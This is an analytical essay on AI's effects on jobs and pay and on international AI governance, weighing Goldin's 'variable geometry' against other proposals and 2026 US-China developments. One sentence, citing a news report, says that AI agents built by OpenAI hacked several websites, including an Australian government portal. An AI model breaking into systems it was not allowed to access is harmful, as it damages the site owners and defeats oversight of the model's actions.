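Experiments support the first step of this argument. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three field experiments in which companies gave randomly chosen developers an AI coding assistant. Across 4,867 developers, those who used it completed about 26% more tasks, with a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. Less experienced developers used the assistant more and gained more from it.

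However, such experiments measure people who already have jobs. If an AI assistant makes one experienced developer fast enough, the company may not hire a beginner, and the beginner's potential gain is then irrelevant. Baldwin's example of copy editors has this problem. He writes that one editor with AI might do the work of a whole team, but he still expects jobs for everyone, for instance in coaching and teaching.

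A McKinsey forecast is less favourable to him. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect the American economy to create more jobs than automation replaces over the next decade, but about 11 million workers may have to change occupation. More than 70% of the shrinking employment could be in the lowest-paid two-fifths of the workforce, and about 60% of the growing employment in the highest-paid two-fifths. About 85% of growing jobs require a credential. Baldwin's nurse, for example, can't take over a doctor's work if the law requires a medical licence, even if AI makes it possible. The forecast covers other economic trends as well as AI, so it doesn't isolate AI's effect on pay.

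Baldwin also accepts that a few people who control AI may become enormously rich, but thinks this matters little if most workers do better. He is more optimistic than the Citi report about the cost of access, and expects developers to keep prices low and sell widely, as Microsoft did with Office.

Acemoglu agrees with Baldwin that AI could help less-skilled workers. One of his examples is a tool that helps electricians diagnose and solve problems. But he doesn't think the market will produce enough of these tools. Tax systems subsidise equipment more than workers and training. Technology companies make money by selling large firms software that automates tasks, and they tend to know little about trades such as electrical work. He points to the Industrial Revolution, when real wages stagnated or fell for decades. Conditions improved from the 1830s, after political reform, labour organisation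 and a change in the direction of technology.

The disagreement is mostly about what companies will choose to build, and the job data so far fit Acemoglu's view better. Entry-level hiring has weakened where firms use AI most, while Baldwin's middle jobs are still a prediction. Acemoglu's account also shows how Goldin could be right on both points, because AI built mainly to replace people can eliminate jobs without saving much.

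### Sharing the gains

Goldin wanted regulation to spread the benefits of AI widely. Koutroumpis was slightly more specific, calling for a "fair redistribution of productivity gains" that would preserve people's incentive to produce the work that the models depend on. Neither said how a government should do this. Goldin argued against universal basic income in a 2018 article, so he would probably not choose equal cash payments to everyone.

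Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, also prioritises jobs over cash payments. In an essay that Irwin and Brown describe, he proposes using revenue from AI's productivity gains to create work in care, education and public services. But the gains must be large enough to pay for those jobs. If AI replaces workers and saves little, as Acemoglu fears, governments will have people to help but little new money to do it. Governments could change the subsidies that favour machines over workers without waiting for AI to make the country richer.

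## Goldin's case for international cooperation, applied to AI

Goldin developed his case for international cooperation almost a decade before ChatGPT, with finance, pandemics and climate change in mind. He argued that links between countries spread harm as well as wealth, that institutions founded in the 1940s cannot contain the harm, and that smaller groups should therefore act without waiting for everyone.

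### How connection spreads harm

In *The Butterfly Defect* (2014), Goldin and the economist Mike Mariathasan argued that globalisation creates systemic risk, the risk that a failure in one part of a connected system spreads and damages the whole. The 2008 financial crisis was one of their examples. Banks around the world had bought securities backed by American mortgages, partly to spread their risks. Because so many held the same securities, they got into trouble together when American homeowners stopped paying. Goldin and Mariathasan wanted governments to manage such risks while keeping the connections, which had also made many countries richer.

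Goldin has more recently used the word "entanglement". In May 2025 he told The Web of Us that events in the poorest village or "the richest lab" could affect his life, and that what he buys, wears and travels in affects people elsewhere and in future generations. This adds a moral claim to the idea of systemic risk. Goldin concluded that people must accept limits on their freedom, and complained that many individuals and countries still act as if they lived on an island.

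AI fits this picture fairly well, although Goldin did not make the connection there. According to *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026), agents built by OpenAI hacked into several websites, including an Australian government portal. Harm can also spread because many countries depend on the same few suppliers. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July discussion among AI policy specialists. Some of them said many of America's partners wanted reassurance about access to US models after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

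### Acting without everyone

In *Divided Nations* (2013), Goldin argued that the UN and the Bretton Woods institutions (the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund) were ill-equipped to manage these risks. They still give the most power to countries that were dominant in the 1940s. Each has its own mandate, but a pandemic affects health, trade and transport at once. Their member governments tend to put short-term national interests first, so rules that need everyone's consent are often weak or late.

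He also proposed rules for acting without unanimity. Governments should take a problem to the global level only if they can't solve it at a lower one. They should then involve the countries and other actors that matter most to that problem, so the membership will differ from one problem to the next. Goldin calls this "variable geometry". Those affected must see the arrangement as legitimate, and someone must be able to enforce it.

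He was kinder to the old institutions on The Web of Us, where he said they had been "incredibly effective" after the war. But he thought the world now had to move beyond them, to "creative coalitions" of businesses, cities, states and countries that want to act. He hoped these would make major advances, but conceded that they would not solve the world's problems, because that requires "much more unanimity".

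In 2013 Goldin emphasised the actors needed to solve a problem, while in 2025 he emphasised those willing to act. The difference matters for AI because a coalition of willing countries is much less useful if the most important ones stay out.

### Populism and the will to cooperate

In the interview, Goldin also explains why he thinks cooperation is getting harder. Change leaves some people behind, and they turn to populists. Populist governments favour protectionism and nationalism, which slow the economy, cost jobs and raise inequality, so more people feel left behind. Goldin expects technology to speed up this cycle. He worries more that protectionism and nationalism also weaken the will to cooperate, leaving countries less able to deal with shared problems (he named extreme weather).

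Some evidence supports the first step in the case of AI. Tanner and colleagues summarised a discussion whose participants saw negative attitudes to AI across Western publics, with job losses the main concern. It is less clear that such fears reduce cooperation on AI, since people who fear losing their jobs may well want more regulation.

President Donald Trump says he objects to international rules because they could hold the United States back in its race with China. That objection does not depend on voters feeling left behind. But nationalism is clearly part of his opposition too. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) quotes him telling the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI.

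Four days later, China and the United States announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents. They did so only a year after Trump had escalated a trade war between them, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two governments can evidently cooperate on AI despite protectionism where both see a danger to themselves.

### What Goldin has said about AI itself

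Goldin's clearest statement on governing AI is still his September 2023 call for "regulatory frameworks and guardrails". The Citi report he co-wrote that month concluded that the world was in an "AI Arms Race", with countries seeking dominance through research and patents. According to the Oxford Martin School, the report also mentioned wider concerns about an existential threat from AI, particularly when regulation varies so much between countries.

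Citi's podcast *The AI Arms Race* (2023), drawn from the report, cites as evidence of a race a 1,300% rise in the cumulative number of papers and other studies on AI between 2003 and 2021, or about 16% a year. This shows that the field grew quickly, but not necessarily that rivals were racing, because a cumulative total can never fall and rivals can read each other's papers. Patents are somewhat better evidence because they give their owners the right to exclude others from using an invention. Citi compared countries on both measures.

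In its first report, in July 2026, the UN's scientific panel on AI put the American share of computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers at roughly 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. The United States also restricts sales of advanced chips to China. These facts make the "arms race" label look more accurate now than the publication figures alone could justify, though it describes these two countries far better than the world as a whole.

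Goldin told The Web of Us that coalitions should make this "our best century" and not, "as is entirely possible, our final century". He had just been discussing extreme weather and the decline of cooperation, and he did not name AI or give a probability. The remark shows that he takes global catastrophe seriously, but it isn't a forecast that AI will cause one.

His other recent interviews on cooperation were mostly about different subjects. In March 2025 he spoke to China Focus about tariffs and the UN, and said the UN becomes more important as global problems increase. In June 2026 he spoke to TVP World about the G7's declaration. He does not appear to have proposed a coalition for AI, so applying variable geometry to AI is an inference from his general view.

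### Could a coalition of the willing govern AI?

A partial coalition can do a lot to limit climate change. If half the world's emitters cut their emissions by 40%, total emissions fall by roughly 20%, even if the others do nothing. The political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman argued in *The AI power paradox* (2023) that AI safety is different, because a single dangerous model could do enormous damage wherever someone built it.

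The contrast is easy to write down. If *e*₁ to *e*ₙ are the efforts of *n* countries, the two outcomes are roughly:

$$\text{climate} = e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_n \qquad\qquad \text{AI safety} = \min(e_1, e_2, \dots, e_n)$$

Every country that joins improves the result in the first case, but in the second the least careful country determines it, so a coalition of all the others achieves nothing.

International cooperation on AI depends heavily on the United States and China. According to the UN panel's figures, a coalition of every other country would have only about 10% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, and only 25% if China joined. Even if the coalition agreed on excellent safety standards, companies could keep building the most powerful models outside it.

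But the second formula is too pessimistic for many AI problems. Bremmer and Suleyman wrote that there is "little use" in regulating AI in some countries if others don't. This is plausible for a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, but much less so for the problems Goldin has written about most. A country that retrains its workers or taxes the gains from AI helps its own people whatever its neighbours do, although companies may move some of their business elsewhere.

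A coalition with a large market can also influence companies outside it. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, describe the "Brussels effect", in which EU rules shape what companies do internationally. This gives the EU some power over American developers even though it builds few of the leading models. That power is limited because a company can withhold a product from Europe, and the rules may not reach a model it uses only internally.

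Another option is to control essential inputs such as advanced chips. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of them, and few companies can make them. Bremmer and Suleyman proposed monitoring chips and data centres with methods from arms control, but noted that a finished model needs far fewer chips to run and is easy to copy. Chip controls could therefore slow the development of a dangerous model but do little once someone had released it.

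Local governments may matter more for AI than one would expect from the computing figures. California requires AI developers to report certain incidents publicly, and it has worked with New York on a common definition of an incident. Because several of the leading developers have their headquarters in California, this small coalition of willing states can reach companies that an international one might not, which is close to what Goldin recommends. Most cities can cut emissions through their buses and buildings, but they have no comparable control over how companies train AI models.

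### International AI governance in 2026

Variable geometry already exists in AI, alongside the UN's own efforts. The main initiatives that Tanner and colleagues describe have very different members and aims:

| Initiative | Members | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN member states, with companies, researchers and civil society | Discussion of opportunities, access, safety and human oversight |
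| AI for Good Global Commission | About 44 heads of state or government, UN agency heads and executives | Access for the 2.2 billion people still offline |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, led by the United States | Secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories, led by China | Cooperation on innovation |

The commission comes closest to Goldin's description because it brings together companies such as Nvidia, Amazon and Anthropic with countries such as Rwanda, Estonia and Singapore. It has chosen a problem where partial action works, since connecting a village in Namibia helps the people there even if no other country does the same.

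Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization are also coalitions of the willing, but the first has formed around the United States and the second around China. No Western country and few African countries have joined the Chinese one. Several participants in the July discussion feared that the two groups would deepen the division of AI governance into American and Chinese camps. Smaller groups can act faster than the UN, but Goldin's proposal doesn't address the possibility that they will compete with each other and deepen this division.

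The UN created its scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the 40-member panel. In its first report, the panel warned that it may be too late to act by the time evidence of a danger is clear. It also found that the capacity of AI agents to do software tasks doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The chairs declined to make policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the evidence.

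Governments first met in the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In the consultations beforehand, they ranked help building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The next session is in May 2027, and the UN has not yet authorised any after that. At the rate the panel reported, the capacity of AI agents will grow roughly three- to sixfold between the two meetings. Some participants in the July discussion still considered Geneva the first real chance for poorer countries to influence global AI governance.

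The White House adviser whom the United States sent to Geneva emphasised adoption and growth. An executive order in June had set up a voluntary system in which developers give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. In September Trump announced a voluntary accord with AI companies that included internal and external reviews. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) quote him praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing" in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*.

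Trump rejected regulation again at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, quotes him opposing "any form of robust regulation", but Hürriyet Daily News quotes him as saying "globalist regulation". Opposition to "robust" regulation would also cover strict American laws, while "globalist" suggests only international ones. Either version rules out the kind of binding agreement that a coalition would need from the United States.

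Days earlier, his government had moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. So the United States does control AI across borders, but it sets the controls alone and aims them at a rival.

At the same summit, President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start unless a human is involved, and that he didn't think competition over AI would affect the agreement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement covers only military use, and Bessent's account doesn't explain how either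 side would verify the other's compliance. But the agreement includes both of the countries that matter most, and the UN is the only larger coalition that also does.

### Other proposals

Roberts and colleagues agree with much of Goldin's diagnosis. They think older international institutions have adapted poorly to a world with more states and more complicated problems. They also see a more basic obstacle in competition between states, which makes each state suspect the others will break an agreement. But they would strengthen and coordinate existing bodies, while Goldin wants to move away from the old structures.

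Their main reason is that new bodies can make matters worse. Four international organisations already work on technical standards for AI, for example, so companies can choose the one that suits them. Roberts and colleagues suggest that the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, could provide expert guidance for now. They draw on climate policy, where governments relied more on action by cities, companies and individual countries after decades of failed attempts at a global deal, up to the Copenhagen conference of 2009. Their approach is close to variable geometry, but puts more emphasis on coordination.

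The rivalry between Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation supports their warning about fragmentation. But existing bodies also have a poor record. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but Roberts and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to implement it. The G7 began an AI governance process in 2023, but its leaders did not mention the process in their 2026 summit texts.

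In 2024, Roberts and colleagues also doubted that a scientific panel for AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel, was feasible. The UN created one in 2025.

Bremmer and Suleyman had proposed such a panel in 2023 as the first of three arrangements. The second was an understanding between the United States and China, perhaps policed by a third party, to prevent an arms race. The third was a "Geotechnology Stability Board", modelled on the board that watches for risks to the world's financial system. It would respond to AI crises and could have extremely dangerous models removed from the internet. The September agreement on an incident channel is a small step towards the second arrangement, but no board like the one they proposed exists.

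Bremmer and Suleyman also want AI companies to attend summits and sign agreements, while governments keep the final say. Goldin likewise wants businesses in his coalitions. The danger is that companies will write rules to suit themselves, and Suleyman was running an AI company, Inflection, when he and Bremmer made the proposal. They cited the Partnership on AI, a forum of companies and non-profits, as a good model. Roberts and colleagues note that the digital rights group Access Now left it in 2020 after concluding that it didn't change how its corporate members behaved.

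Companies now take part in some international discussions. In June 2026, France invited the heads of several AI companies to a working lunch with G7 leaders. But company leaders disagree about the risks. Rugaber and colleagues report that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for leading firms to slow down, and that Elon Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted safety measures to catch up. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, played down the danger of runaway AI. A coalition of willing companies would probably leave some large competitors free to continue, and its members would fall behind them.

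Bremmer still thinks neither companies nor the US government can oversee AI alone. In GZERO Media's *Why AI needs a global referee* (2026), he argues that regulation by one country won't work when start-ups already use cheap and increasingly competitive Chinese models.

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist who has written a book on Google DeepMind, puts more emphasis on the two leading powers, the United States and China. In Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), an interview from September, he calls for urgent regulation and expects that Europe will have to follow the American lead. In an op-ed described by The Wire China, he argues that American controls on chip exports have failed and that the United States and China should reach an agreement on AI safety, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons.

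Mallaby's approach fits the distribution of computing power better than a coalition of the willing does. It also fits the rule in *Divided Nations* about involving the actors that matter most, but it relies heavily on an American government that opposes strong regulation. The nuclear comparison also has limits, because governments controlled nuclear weapons, while private companies control most advanced AI and anyone can copy a released model.

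*Breaking the deadlock* (2026), a Chatham House research paper from March, is more pessimistic about all such plans. It considers coordination "close to impossible" under present political and economic conditions, and advises governments and companies to prepare for what they could agree on after an AI crisis. The institutions that Goldin wants to move beyond are a precedent, since governments created them during and just after a world war. The US–China agreements since March suggest that limited coordination is possible without a disaster. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain could use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails against losing control of AI, but only if the United States and China take part.
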